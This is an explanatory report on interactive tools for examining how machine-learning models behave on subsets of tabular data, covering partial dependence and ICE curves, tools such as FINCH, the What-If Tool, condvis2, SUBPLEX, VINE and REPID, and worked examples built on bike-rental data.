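# Interactive tools for exploring how a model behaves on different subsets of data

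## What does it mean for a model to behave differently on different data?

Subset exploration tools let a person pick out part of a dataset and see how a machine-learning model behaves on that part. They belong to interpretability, the study of how people can find out what a trained model does. A user might start with a chart of the model's average predictions, restrict it to weekends, then to winter weekends, and watch the chart change at each step. Most of these tools work on data in tables. Subset exploration tools address a weakness of fixed charts, which usually average over the whole dataset and so can misdescribe large parts of it.

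### A model of bike rentals

Papers on these tools often use the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bike Sharing* dataset (2013). It holds rental counts from the Capital Bikeshare system for 2011 and 2012, and its hourly version has 17,379 rows. Each row is called an instance and covers one hour of rentals. The recorded properties of that hour are called features, including the hour of the day, the temperature, the humidity, and whether the day was a working day, meaning neither a weekend nor a holiday.

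A model is a function that takes the features of an instance and returns a prediction, in this case a number of rentals. Training adjusts the function until its predictions come close to the recorded counts. In *Effector*, a software package for explaining models, Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on 11 of the features. The network predicts fairly well. Its root mean squared error on test data, a measure of the typical miss, was about 54 rentals, while the counts have a standard deviation of 181. But it has three hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 256 neurons, and nobody can tell from these how the network uses the hour of the day, so people draw plots to find out.

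### The average curve

The best-known plot of this kind is the partial dependence plot, or PDP, which the statistician Jerome Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced. To draw one for the hour of the day, take every row in the dataset, overwrite its hour with 8 am, leave everything else in the row as it was, and ask the model for a prediction. The average of all those predictions is the height of the curve at 8 am. Then do the same for 9 am, and so on around the clock. In symbols, for a model $\hat f$, a feature $j$ and a value $v$ of that feature:

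$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f\big(v,\; x^{(i)}_{-j}\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of instances and $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ is all the features of instance $i$ except $j$, at their recorded values. With 17,379 rows and 24 hours, a full curve takes about 417,000 predictions. The method uses only the model's predictions, so it works on any model that returns them. It can be unreliable when features are correlated, because overwriting one may create an impossible hour, such as a July hour in winter.

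Now some invented numbers. Suppose the model predicts 400 rentals at 8 am on workdays, when people ride to the office, and 100 at 8 am on days off. Five days in seven are workdays. The PDP at 8 am then stands at

$$\tfrac{5}{7}\times 400 + \tfrac{2}{7}\times 100 \approx 314.$$

The model's predictions for 8 am average 314 rentals, but it does not predict 314 for any kind of day, so the average describes both groups poorly.

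A single hour shows only a difference in level, though, which may not be serious. We need a second hour to see whether the shape of the curve is wrong too. Suppose the model predicts 200 rentals at 2 pm on workdays and 500 at 2 pm on days off.

| Hour | Workdays | Days off | Average curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 am | 400 | 100 | 314 |
| 2 pm | 200 | 500 | 286 |

Between the two hours, the model's predictions halve on workdays and rise fivefold on days off. These changes nearly cancel in the average curve, which is almost flat, so a reader who saw only that curve would conclude that the model makes little distinction between morning and afternoon.

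### When one feature changes the effect of another

The table shows a feature interaction, where the effect of one feature on the prediction depends on the value of another. Changing the hour from 8 am to 2 pm lowers the prediction by 200 rentals on a workday but raises it by 400 on a day off.

If the two afternoon figures were swapped, so that the model predicted 500 rentals at 2 pm on workdays and 200 on days off, the interaction would disappear. Moving from morning to afternoon would add 100 predicted rentals on either kind of day, and the average curve would also rise by 100, from 314 to 414. The average curve would then have the right shape for both groups, though its level would still fit neither.

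Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, state the general condition. If feature $j$ interacts with nothing else, the model splits into two parts that simply add up:

$$\hat f(x) = h_j(x_j) + h_{-j}(x_{-j})$$

The first part depends only on feature $j$ and the second only on the other features. The original table fails this test. *Feature Interaction*, a textbook chapter, works through a similar example with house prices. Using its method, we can start from the 100 rentals at 8 am on a day off, add 300 for a workday and 400 for the afternoon, and get 800 for a workday afternoon. The model predicts 200, and the difference of minus 600 is the interaction.

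Friedman's 2001 paper presents the average curve as a useful summary when the effect of the plotted feature does not depend too strongly on the other features. The curve completely captures the nature of the effect when the plotted feature's contribution is either added to or multiplied by that of the rest. In the multiplied case, the curves for different instances have different heights but the same proportions. As a check, Friedman suggested computing the curve for a few randomly chosen instances and comparing those curves with the average.

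Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, turned that check into a plot. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots $\hat f(v, x^{(i)}_{-j})$ for a single instance $i$ as the value $v$ of feature $j$ varies. The PDP is the average of all the ICE curves. The curves are parallel if the plotted feature doesn't interact with other features in the model, so curves that cross or fan out show that it does.

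Goldstein and colleagues' first demonstration uses simulated data, so the right answer is known in advance. For each unit increase in a feature $X_2$, the outcome falls by 5 when another feature, $X_3$, is negative and rises by 5 when $X_3$ is zero or more. Each case covers about half the data. They generated 1,000 instances, fitted a standard tree-based model and drew the PDP for $X_2$. It was nearly flat, as if $X_2$ did not matter. The ICE plot showed one group of lines rising and another falling.

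They found a milder version in real data, in a model of house prices across Boston census tracts. The average curve for the age of the homes was largely flat, with perhaps a slight decline. Colouring the ICE curves by the number of rooms suggested that predicted prices rose with age in tracts with larger homes and fell with age in tracts with smaller ones. But the analyst had to choose which feature to colour by. As Herbinger and colleagues point out, ICE curves show that the effect varies but not which other feature is responsible, and colour helps less as the interactions get more complicated. Splitting the data by a candidate feature and drawing a separate curve for each part is a direct way to check whether that feature is responsible.

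### How much the average leaves out

Interactions between features matter quite a lot for predicting bike rentals. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation Plots*, from the documentation of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, includes an experiment that trains the same kind of model twice on a sample of the rental data, the second time with all interactions forbidden. On the following year's data, the first model had an R², the share of the variation in actual rentals that the predictions account for, of 0.62, and the second had 0.38.

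Gkolemis and colleagues instead measured how much of their network's behaviour a set of plots can reproduce. One average curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions. Allowing separate curves for some subsets raised this to 90.2%. Most of the gain came from splitting the curve for the hour of the day, because the network predicts two commuting peaks on working days and a single leisure peak on other days. Temperature is a third feature in this interaction. It changes the curve again on days off, which Gkolemis and colleagues put down to leisure riders wanting warm weather.

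Bike rentals are a popular teaching example because commuters and leisure riders behave so differently, so they shouldn't be taken as typical. Friedman's 2001 paper includes a contrasting case, a model of income built from 9,409 questionnaires that shoppers in the San Francisco Bay Area had filled in. Letting the model use interactions only reduced its error, relative to always guessing the same income, from 0.60 to 0.59. On data like that, the average curves describe the model's behavior almost completely, and there is little for a subset tool to find. A PDP looks the same in both situations, so the reader has to check which one applies.

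### The whole model, one prediction, or a subset

Researchers usually sort explanations by how much of the data they cover. A global explanation, such as a PDP, describes the model as a whole. A local explanation describes a single prediction, and a regional explanation describes how the model treats one subset. *VINE* (Britton, 2019), an early tool of this kind, illustrates all three with bike rentals. The global explanation is "Temperature increases ridership," and the local one is "Ridership would have been 10% higher if it hadn't rained." The regional one is that temperature increases ridership on weekends but has less effect on weekdays.

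Britton argues for the middle level because the global and local levels both fall short. The global statement may be false for days of pouring rain, when temperature perhaps makes no difference. The local statement may hold for only that one day, and reading ten explanations out of 100,000 is not a practical way to debug a model. Local explanations may also be wrong about the very instance they explain. The more recent *Regional Explanations* (2026) tested LIME and Shapley values, two common methods for dividing the credit for a prediction among the features, in settings where the features that mattered were known. Both could fail, even with independent features and perfect estimation. The paper is not a neutral source, since it proposes a regional method as the replacement, but it did check the methods against known answers.

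*GRANITE* (2026), a framework for comparing explanation methods, formally defines a model's behavior on a subset by dividing the space of possible feature values into non-overlapping regions and applying an ordinary explanation method using only the data inside one region. For a PDP, this means keeping the formula above but averaging only over the instances in the subset. With the subset "workdays", the invented curve correctly passes through 400 at 8 am.

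Usage is looser than the definition. Different research communities call subsets slices, subgroups, cohorts or regions, and in many interactive tools the subsets overlap. For example, "weekends" and "winter" both include winter weekends. Researchers also disagree about whether users or algorithms should choose the subsets. Britton regards subsets that users pick by hand as useful but incomplete, because the user's categories may not match the distinctions that the model draws. An algorithm's categories, however, may mean nothing to the user. This report uses the term "regional explanation" whether a user or an algorithm chooses the subsets.

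### Curves and summary measures

A tool can show a model's behavior on a subset as a dependence curve or a summary measure. A dependence curve is a line showing how the model's average prediction varies with one feature. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) presents a tool that redraws this curve each time the user adds a condition. A summary measure is a single number for the whole subset, such as the model's error rate. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) presents a tool that lists subgroups and lets the user rank them by error rate, among other measures.

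Neither can replace the other. In the invented table, the model's mean prediction over the two hours is 300 on both workdays and days off. A tool that reported only this mean would make the two subsets look identical, although their curves run in opposite directions. Curves can also match when errors differ. Suppose the model's curve is the same for clear and snowy mornings, but real riders stay home in the snow. The model's errors on snowy mornings will then be large. A PDP alone cannot reveal these errors, because it is drawn from only the model and some instances, and finding them requires the true rental counts.

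### Who looks at subsets, and why

Most, but not all, users of these tools build models. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and sorted the people involved with a model into builders, "breakers" and consumers. Breakers are domain experts, product managers and auditors who look for faults without necessarily knowing much machine learning. Builders and breakers commonly tested a model by assembling sets of cases on which it ought to behave in a certain way and checking what it did, which is subset analysis whether or not they use the term. The interviewees were recruited through personal contacts and referrals, so the study is better evidence of what people do than of how many do it.

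Debugging is the most obvious use. The ten developers interviewed for *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) mentioned it, along with improving performance, communicating with colleagues and discovering new knowledge. All ten relied somewhere in their work on rankings of features by average importance, and some knew that the averaging could mislead.

Fairness is a stronger reason to distrust an average. Okeson and colleagues warn that an average can hide harmful behaviour towards a particular group, such as older patients in a medical model. One expert whom Sivaraman and colleagues consulted had built a model to screen clinical trial participants and wanted to know which kinds of people it tended to exclude. The expert compared subgroups by race, gender and socioeconomic status, first one factor at a time and then in combination, since a model can appear fair on each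 factor separately and still treat people with one combination badly.

The remaining use is learning about the data, and through it about the world. Medical researchers, for example, search trial results for groups of patients in whom a treatment worked unusually well or badly. This use calls for the most care. Britton retells a well-known case in which an interpretable model of pneumonia risk contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk. The data did contain this pattern, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and treated those patients aggressively, which improved their outcomes. A curve for the asthma patients would have described the model correctly, but anyone who took it as a fact about asthma would have given those patients low priority for treatment.

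## How does a user select a subset and refine it feature by feature?

To see how a model behaves on a subset, a user first has to choose which instances belong to it. The simplest method is a filter, such as "days off in winter", which keeps only the rows that satisfy it. Filters work well for features with only a few values, but less well for features like temperature or income, where few rows share exactly the same value. Each added filter also leaves fewer rows to average over. Tool builders have found several ways around these problems, each better suited to some questions than others.

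### Starting from one instance

FINCH begins with a single instance and gathers others like it. The user loads a model and a table of data, then picks a row from the table or makes one up. In Kleinau and colleagues' running example, the instance is 3 am on a winter day off.

FINCH's opening screen shows a small dependence curve for every feature. Clicking on one, such as hour of the day, puts that feature on the horizontal axis of a larger plot. The curve in this plot covers the whole dataset and peaks around the rush hours. Its height at 8 am is the average of the model's predictions for the real 8 am rows, so unlike a PDP, FINCH doesn't overwrite any feature values.

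The user then adds a second feature, whether the day was a working day. The chosen hour fell on a day off, so FINCH draws a new curve using only hours from days off. A single afternoon peak replaces the rush-hour peaks. Adding the season narrows the subset to winter days off, and the curve drops because fewer people cycle in winter. The order in which the user adds these two features changes the intermediate curve but not the final one.

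The user never types in a condition, because the chosen instance supplies every value. This keeps the number of plots small, since FINCH shows only the group around that instance. Working day and season together divide the data into eight groups, and adding three kinds of weather would make 24. To see winter workdays, the user has to change the instance. FINCH is therefore better for explaining the model's prediction for a particular hour than for surveying the model's overall behavior.

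### Which instances count as similar

Ideally every row in the subset would match the chosen instance exactly on the added features. Since that often leaves too few rows, FINCH measures how far each row is from the chosen one. Let $C$ be the features that the user has added, leaving out the one on the horizontal axis, and let $z_{ij}$ be the value of feature $j$ for row $i$ after rescaling, which gives all features equal weight. With $a$ as the chosen instance, the distance is

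$$d_i = \sqrt{\sum_{j \in C} \left(z_{ij} - z_{aj}\right)^2}$$

A row enters the subset if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it is among the 5% of rows with the smallest distance;
- it is among the 50 rows with the smallest distance;
- its distance is at most 0.1 times the number of features in $C$, which FINCH treats as "almost identical".

Kleinau and colleagues chose these numbers by experiment. The minimum of 50 protects small datasets, and the last condition mainly applies to features with few values, where very many rows may match exactly.

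FINCH's copy of the bike data has 13,903 rows, so 5% is about 695. Weekends and public holidays together make up somewhat more than two sevenths of the calendar, or over 4,000 rows. These rows are all at distance zero from the chosen hour, so they are all included in the subset.

| Features added | Rows that match exactly | Nearest 5% | Rows in the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,903 | – | 13,903 |
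| Day off | over 4,000 | 695 | over 4,000 |
| Day off, winter | about 1,000 | 695 | about 1,000 |

The winter curve has 24 points, one for each hour of the day, so each point averages around 40 rows, which is still a reasonable number. Suppose the user then adds snow, and only 80 of the winter rows had any. The 5% rule keeps the subset at 695 rows, so FINCH fills the other 615 places with the next most similar hours. Nearly nine tenths of the curve for "snowy winter days off" would then come from hours that fail at least one of the three conditions. A strict filter would have given a ragged curve with about three rows behind each point, while FINCH gives a steadier curve for a less precisely defined group.

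The subset in the *Titanic* example is small from the start. The dataset has 1,047 passengers, so 5% is about 52, just above the minimum of 50. The minimum applies only to datasets of fewer than 1,000 rows. Kleinau and colleagues put ticket class on the horizontal axis and choose a 30-year-old woman. If the subset holds only the nearest 52 passengers, each of the three classes has about 17 on average, and a few unusual people can move a point.

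How many more passengers the "almost identical" condition includes depends on the rescaling, which Kleinau and colleagues do not specify. Suppose ages run from 0 to 80 and the tool rescales them to run from 0 to 1. With age as the only added feature, a distance of 0.1 is eight years, so everyone from 22 to 38 counts as almost identical to the 30-year-old. Adding sex excludes men but raises the limit to 0.2, so women from 14 to 46 now qualify. The refined subset would then contain women who were not in the broader one. If the tool instead divides ages by their standard deviation, about 14 years, both limits allow an age difference of less than three years. On any scale, though, the limit grows with each feature the user adds, so a refinement may add passengers as well as remove them.

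FINCH needs numbers to calculate distances, so categories must be coded as numbers. The bike data codes winter as 0, spring as 1, summer as 2 and autumn as 3, which puts winter and autumn furthest apart even though they are adjacent in the calendar. When FINCH has to top up a winter subset, it will therefore add spring hours before autumn ones. Users can avoid this by giving each season its own yes/no column, but they then have more columns to add.

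Loose matching is most needed when every feature is continuous. In a California housing dataset of 16,512 areas, the nearest 5% is about 826 areas. Kleinau and colleagues plotted predicted house value against median income, then selected areas with about 2,000 residents. The curve kept its shape but levelled off at a lower value at the highest incomes. When they also selected for a total of about 1,000 rooms, which implies crowded housing, the predictions fell sharply and the curve was flat at low incomes. Few areas can have had exactly those figures, so a strict filter would have left little data to plot.

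### Reading the display

A user who adds four features has produced five curves, which is too many for one plot. FINCH keeps only three: a grey curve for all the data, a strong purple curve for the current subset, and a paler one for the previous subset. It fills the gap between the previous and current curves with colour to draw the user's eye to what the latest feature changed. The user can also switch to comparing the current subset with the grey curve, which shows how unusual the whole combination of features is.

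A horizontal line marks the model's mean prediction, with red above it and blue below. One vertical axis shows distance from that mean, and another shows actual values. A green line marks the chosen instance, here at 3 am.

FINCH helps the user decide which feature to add next by showing small previews of the curve each one would produce. It ranks the previews by the strength of the interaction, ignoring any uniform shift of the whole curve up or down, and measures that strength only at the chosen instance's position on the horizontal axis. This makes sense for someone trying to explain a prediction for 3 am. But a feature that greatly changes the curve during the morning rush and has no effect at night could rank near the bottom, and a user who wanted to understand the whole curve might never add it.

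The rest of the display is meant to keep users from trusting a curve too much. Heatmaps show the distribution of the subset's values on each selected feature, next to the distribution for all the data. In the snow example, the heatmap would show that most hours had no snow. But brightness is relative, so a subset of 50 rows can look as solid as one of 5,000, and users also need to check the row count.

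Because FINCH averages real rows, it can also plot the average true outcome as a dotted line and use colour to mark where the model's predictions were too high or too low. For 30-year-old women on the *Titanic*, this view showed that the model underestimated survival in every class. The dotted line is also an average, so it may be a poor estimate where there are few rows. The model was trained on the rows in these examples, and models usually fit their training data better than new data, so close agreement between the two lines is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be on new data.

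Another view adds a band around the curve showing one standard deviation of the predictions at each point. In the bike data, the band is widest at the peaks. Its width measures how much the predictions vary among the rows behind each point, not how unsure the model is about any single prediction. A wide band suggests that the subset still mixes different kinds of hours and may be worth refining further.

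FINCH smooths the curves of features with more than 24 distinct values, a limit Kleinau and colleagues chose so that the hour of the day would keep its sharp peaks. The smoothing gets stronger as the subset gets smaller. This removes random jumps, but those jumps are also a sign that the curve is based on little data. Users can turn the smoothing off, and for small subsets they probably should.

### Changing one instance by hand

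FINCH grew out of older tools, some of which let the user alter an instance and see how the prediction changes, rather than select a subset. One is Prospector, which Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016) describe in *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* and demonstrate on a model that predicts disease risk from patients' health records.

Prospector shows each feature of a patient as a horizontal bar, coloured by the risk the model would predict at each value. A circular label marks the patient's actual value, and the user can drag it to change the value and see the predicted risk update at once. The user can sort the bars to put the most influential features first, or have the tool mark, for each feature, the change that would alter the risk most. The user can also move several labels to build a fictional patient and test a combination of values that may not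 occur in the data.

This freedom also lets users choose impossible values. Prospector greys out values known to be impossible and snaps the label back to the nearest possible one. But values that are each possible on their own can still combine to describe a patient who could not exist, and we learn little from a model's prediction for such a patient.

The tool also draws ordinary PDPs, with a histogram of the data underneath. In one, Krause and colleagues noticed that the predicted risk dipped for patients with average blood glucose, though they had expected risk simply to rise with glucose. The histogram showed that most patients had exactly the average value. Somebody had filled in the missing measurements with the average, so the model's prediction there mostly reflected patients whose glucose nobody had measured. FINCH also fills gaps in a user's made-up instance with the mean, so a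 user who leaves fields blank could be misled in the same way.

Two years after Prospector, Google's *The What-If Tool* (2018) announced a free tool for probing models without writing code. Until then, people who wanted to probe a model often had to write a new program for each one, which excluded non-programmers. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues give the fullest account of the tool in *The What-If Tool* (2019). They first had journalists and activists in mind, among others, but found that people who already had a trained model and a dataset tended to be fairly technical.

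Wexler and colleagues' main example is a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. One person in the data had capital gains of $3,411, and the network gave a score of 0.336 for high income. When the user raises the gains to $20,000 and runs the model again, the score rises to 0.991, as expected. The tool can also find the most similar person whom the model places in the opposite class, which Wexler and colleagues call a counterfactual example. That person was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gains.

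It looks odd that both more gains and no gains should go with a higher income. A curve for this feature explained why by showing that the network predicts a lower income for people with small gains than for people with none or a lot. About 90% of the people in the data have zero gains, so knowing that someone has none reveals little about them. A user editing one value would have found this only if they had thought to try zero.

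When a user searches for a similar person, the result depends on how the What-If Tool measures the distance between two people. For a numerical feature, the tool divides the difference between their values by that feature's standard deviation. For a categorical feature, if their values differ, it uses the probability that two random people share the same value. It then adds up the results for all the features. A mismatch on a categorical feature with hundreds of equally common values therefore adds almost nothing to the distance.

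This affects one of the case studies, in which a group of MIT students trained a model to imitate Boston police officers' decisions on whether to frisk the people they stopped. The nearest opposite case was often identical apart from the officer's ID number and the date and time, and the students concluded that the officer was the most important feature. The model's output clearly could flip with the officer. But because the data includes many officers, changing the officer adds the least distance under the distance rule, so we should expect the officer to differ often in nearest cases, and how often it does isn't a good measure of its importance.

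A researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 rows and the model the company was using, and saw that the curve for a feature they had expected to matter a good deal was flat for every row. An unnoticed bug had been keeping that feature from reaching the model in live use.

The What-If Tool also lets users sort instances into bins by one or two features. A separate tab compares error rates across groups, such as each combination of sex and race, but it allows at most two features, so users cannot keep refining a subset there as they can in FINCH. The tab suits someone who already knows which groups to compare. The tool runs its calculations in the computer's own memory, which keeps sensitive data off remote servers but limits the tool to about 100,000 rows of ordinary tabular data on a standard laptop.

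### Fixing the other features and showing what data is nearby

Editing shows the user a prediction but gives no sign of whether any real instances resemble the edited one. An R package called condvis2 puts that information on the same plot. As Hurley, O'Connell and Domijan (2021), in *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models*, explain, the user chooses one or two features to plot and fixes all the others at particular values. The package draws the model's predictions along the plotted feature, then adds the real observations whose other features are close to the fixed values. Observations fade as they get further away:

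$$s_i = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance between observation $i$ and the fixed values, and $s_i$ sets how strongly its dot appears. An exact match has full colour, and an observation at distance $\sigma$ or more is invisible. A slider controls $\sigma$, which starts at one standard deviation. By default, categories must match exactly. If that leaves nothing on the plot, the user can switch to a distance that counts mismatches instead of excluding observations that have any.

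For bike rentals, the plot might show rentals against temperature for a working day in summer 2011 with good weather. Clicking on the humidity and wind speed panels moves the fixed point. When Hurley and colleagues clicked on 90% humidity with a light wind, the package still drew a complete curve, but only one faint observation remained beside it, so viewers could see that the curve was almost pure extrapolation.

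FINCH and condvis2 both calculate which rows are similar, but only FINCH uses those rows to compute its curve. In condvis2, they are shown only for context, and the curve would be the same without them. When there is too little data, condvis2 shows a precise curve in an empty space, while FINCH shows a curve for a group that differs from the one the user asked for, which is harder to notice.

It is also much more common, because condvis2 fixes every feature on display and FINCH only the ones the user has added. Hurley and colleagues counted how many observations were visible in datasets of 2,000 rows and 15 numerical features. At randomly chosen observations, the average was 8 for decathlon results, 16 for house sales in Ames, Iowa, and 1 (the chosen observation itself) for simulated data with unrelated features. A user who picks points at random will therefore mostly see hardly any data.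 More observations were visible at the centres of clusters, 23 and 34 on the two real datasets, and condvis2 can take the user on a tour of such points.

With patience, the method can find interactions among three features. In a model of the bike data, humidity made almost no difference to predicted rentals in spring 2011. Predicted rentals were higher in spring 2012, especially on warm days, and high humidity reduced them in autumn 2012. Hurley and colleagues used these findings to build a simpler model with only a few chosen interactions. On test data, its typical error was about 670 rentals, compared with 748 for the original random forest, although the random forest had fitted the training data better. This is a larger demonstrated benefit than most explorations of this kind produce, though it comes from one dataset and one split.

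The package handles up to about 100,000 rows and 30 features. Beyond that, Hurley and colleagues advise displaying only the important features. The package holds the others at their starting values throughout, because they are still inputs to the model. If one of them matters after all, the curve may not represent the observations drawn next to it.

### Building named groups

All of these methods center on a single instance or point. Users often want to compare whole groups and return to them later, so they need a way to name and save groups.

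Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox includes a dashboard that lets the user select a subset with ordinary filters. It came out of the interpret-community project, whose *Visualizations* describes how it works. The user creates a "cohort" by combining conditions, such as age under 30 and sex female. The cohort is then available in all four tabs, which cover the model's performance, the data, each feature's average importance, and individual predictions. In the performance tab, the user can check whether the model makes more errors for employees over 35 than for younger ones, then see in the next tab how the two groups differ in the data. A chart of feature importance can show up to three cohorts side by side. The last tab has ICE curves and lets the user edit an instance, much as the What-If Tool does.

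A filter has the advantage of making clear who is in the group. A colleague can recreate the group from its description, and an auditor can ask for the same group next year. Neither is easy with a group defined as "the 695 hours most similar to this one". But the user has to think of the right conditions and cut-offs, and a cut-off can be arbitrary, as in the dashboard's own example of splitting employees at 35. A filter also doesn't add people when few match, so a cohort built from four or five conditions may be very small.

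*SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2018), a tool from New York University, the bank Capital One and the University of São Paulo, groups instances by the features that appear to have driven the model's predictions. It starts from the weights that a local method such as LIME gives to each instance's features. Two loan applicants go in the same group if similar features drove their predictions, even when the applicants have little in common.

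SUBPLEX sorts the instances into initial clusters and draws each instance as a dot on a flat map, where nearby dots have similar weights. The user can draw a loop around any set of dots. Bar charts then compare the average weights inside the loop with those of the surrounding clusters, and the user can save the selected dots as a new group with its own colour. Because SUBPLEX runs inside a Jupyter notebook, where many data scientists write their code, the user can also send a selection to the notebook as a table, or use a list of row numbers from the notebook to select dots on the map. Chan and colleagues first built a separate web application, but the data scientists they worked with did not want to leave the notebook.

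One of these experts used SUBPLEX to test a credit model trained on 6,600 applicants. The expert added several columns of random numbers to the data, retrained the model and looked for applicants whose predictions seemed to depend on the noise. The noise had little weight in clusters where the predictions had strong, clear reasons, and relatively more in clusters where they didn't. The expert merged the applicants affected by noise from several clusters into one group and decided to try generating more data like theirs. A filter on age or income would not have picked out this group, because its members were alike only in how the model reached their predictions.

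A user who selects a subset by drawing a loop on the map has trouble saying who is in it, because the loop has no description such as "under 30". When Chan and colleagues showed the tool to five other data scientists, some asked where the axes were, and one asked "what does this space actually means". Positions on the map only approximate how similar the weights are. The map also depends on the local explanations being right, and *Regional Explanations* found that LIME's could be wrong even in easy conditions. A tidy cluster might therefore reflect a quirk of the explanation method as much as anything in the model.

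### Which tools are still maintained

Most of the older tools still matter more for their ideas than as actively developed software. The What-If Tool's latest release dates from October 2021, and RepositoryStats counted only six changes to the main code between the start of 2022 and February 2025. Ecosyste.ms recorded an update in September 2024 and did not list the project as archived in May 2025. TensorFlow's official guide, *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard*, carried no warning about the tool's status in December 2025, so a newcomer could easily take it for a current product.

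The cohort dashboard has moved to the Responsible AI Toolbox, where it is part of a package called raiwidgets. Interpret-Community, which describes itself as experimental, directs users there. In January 2025, RepositoryStats' *microsoft / responsible-ai-toolbox* page listed the latest release as July 2024. In May 2026, depscope's *raiwidgets* page still listed version 0.36.0, with about 1,700 downloads a week, so people are using the package even though new releases have stopped.

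R Observatory's page for *condvis2* shows a last release in September 2022 and no activity in its code repository since. The package still installs and runs, since it passed all the automated checks of CRAN, the main library of R packages, in October 2026. O'Connell, Hurley and Domijan (2026) updated *condvis*, the package it was meant to replace, more recently, in March 2026.

FINCH is newer than all of these, and its code is public. The version in its paper loads only models saved with Python 3.11 and scikit-learn 1.5.1, so anyone with a model from another release may have to retrain it or adapt the code.

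## How can a tool suggest which subsets to look at?

FINCH, the What-If Tool and cohort dashboards require the user to supply a starting instance or a condition, so users mostly check what they already suspect. Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed a fairness expert who had measured disparities in medical records containing thousands of diagnosis codes. The expert's team could not justify a choice of codes from the data alone, so they reviewed the literature and kept the ones already known to show disparities. This choice was defensible, but it was unlikely to reveal a disparity that nobody had written about.

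Checking every subset soon becomes impossible. With 100 features that each take two values, there are 200 single conditions, 19,800 pairs and almost 1.3 million triples. FINCH's previews narrow the choice, but only around one chosen instance. Other tools search the whole dataset, using different criteria. VINE, REPID, GADGET and PDPilot compare the shapes of curves, while Divisi looks for subsets where a number such as the error rate is unusual.

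### Clustering the curves first

VINE starts by computing an ICE curve for every instance and grouping similar curves into clusters. Britton first tried comparing the heights of the curves, but this produced groups that were visibly wrong. Comparing their slopes worked better. For example, a curve that runs through 100, 200 and 300 rentals and one that runs through 400, 500 and 600 are far apart in height but describe the same effect.

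At this point each cluster is only a list of rows. To describe it, VINE fits a decision tree, a model that sorts rows using yes-or-no questions about their features. VINE limits the tree to one question, the one that best separates the rows in the cluster from all the others.

Several clusters often end up with nearly the same description. VINE merges two clusters if their rules use the same feature, point in the same direction and have thresholds within 5% of the feature's range. If temperatures run from 0 to 40 degrees, "above 20" and "above 21.5" merge, while "above 20" and "above 23" stay separate. (Britton's text takes the range from the plotted feature instead of the one in the rule. That would mean dividing degrees by hours in some plots, so it is probably a slip.)

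The user sees the ordinary PDP as a black line, with a coloured line for each remaining cluster. In the plot for the hour of the day, one coloured line lacked rush-hour peaks and was labelled "not a working day", though nobody had asked about working days. The plot for felt temperature was less predictable. The PDP showed a large rise in rentals at around 75°F, but the rise was stronger in the late afternoon and evening, and mostly absent in the morning and early afternoon until it got very hot. On warm winter days, rentals rose especially high, and at a lower temperature. Britton points out that a company that looked only at the PDP might have cut its winter fleet.

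In VINE, a cluster's label and its line describe slightly different rows. Suppose a cluster holds 1,000 hours, of which 800 fall on days off. VINE labels it "day off", but the line averages all 1,000 curves and leaves out hours from days off that landed in other clusters. The display gives each label's accuracy, so users can check how large the mismatch is. Some rows satisfy two labels, and others satisfy none.

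The user also has to choose the number of clusters. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, tried VINE on simulated data in which one feature's effect had a slope of −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on two other features. With two clusters, VINE divided the curves sensibly by the more important of those two features. With five, it merged the clusters into three, two of which still mixed clearly different curves. The inventors of a competing method ran this test, but the problem also applies to real data, where the user doesn't know how many clusters to ask for.

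### Splitting the data until the curves agree

REPID, the competing method, works in the opposite order, first trying possible descriptions, such as "working day" or "temperature above 20", and then measuring how similar the curves are within each resulting subset. Every subset therefore matches its description exactly, and no two subsets overlap.

REPID first subtracts from each ICE curve its own mean, so that only the shape is left. It then measures how far the curves in a group $G$ are from the group's average:

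$$R(G) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{i \in G} \left( c_i(v_k) - \bar{c}_G(v_k) \right)^2$$

Here $v_1, \dots, v_m$ are the values along the horizontal axis, $c_i$ is the centred curve of instance $i$, and $\bar{c}_G$ is the average of the centred curves in the group. If all the curves have the same shape, $R(G)$ is zero. Herbinger and colleagues prove that $R(G)$ depends only on interactions with the plotted feature, not on the feature's own effect.

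Four invented curves are enough to work through an example of a split. Their averages match the figures for workdays and days off in the first section's table.

| Instance | 8 am | 2 pm | Mean | Centred, 8 am | Centred, 2 pm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday, cold | 380 | 200 | 290 | +90 | −90 |
| Workday, warm | 420 | 200 | 310 | +110 | −110 |
| Day off, cold | 100 | 400 | 250 | −150 | +150 |
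| Day off, warm | 100 | 600 | 350 | −250 | +250 |

The centred values at 8 am average −50, so the four curves are 140, 160, 100 and 200 away from the average. The squares of these distances add up to 95,200. The distances at 2 pm are the same, so the total is 190,400. REPID then tries each possible split and adds up the squared distances that remain in the two parts.

| Split | Remaining in each part | Total |
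|---|---|---|
| None | – | 190,400 |
| Cold or warm | 57,600 and 129,600 | 187,200 |
| Workday or day off | 400 and 10,000 | 10,400 |

Splitting by temperature barely helps, because each part still contains one falling curve and one rising curve. Splitting by working day removes 94.5% of the disagreement, so REPID chooses it. The percentage also measures how strongly working day interacts with the hour.

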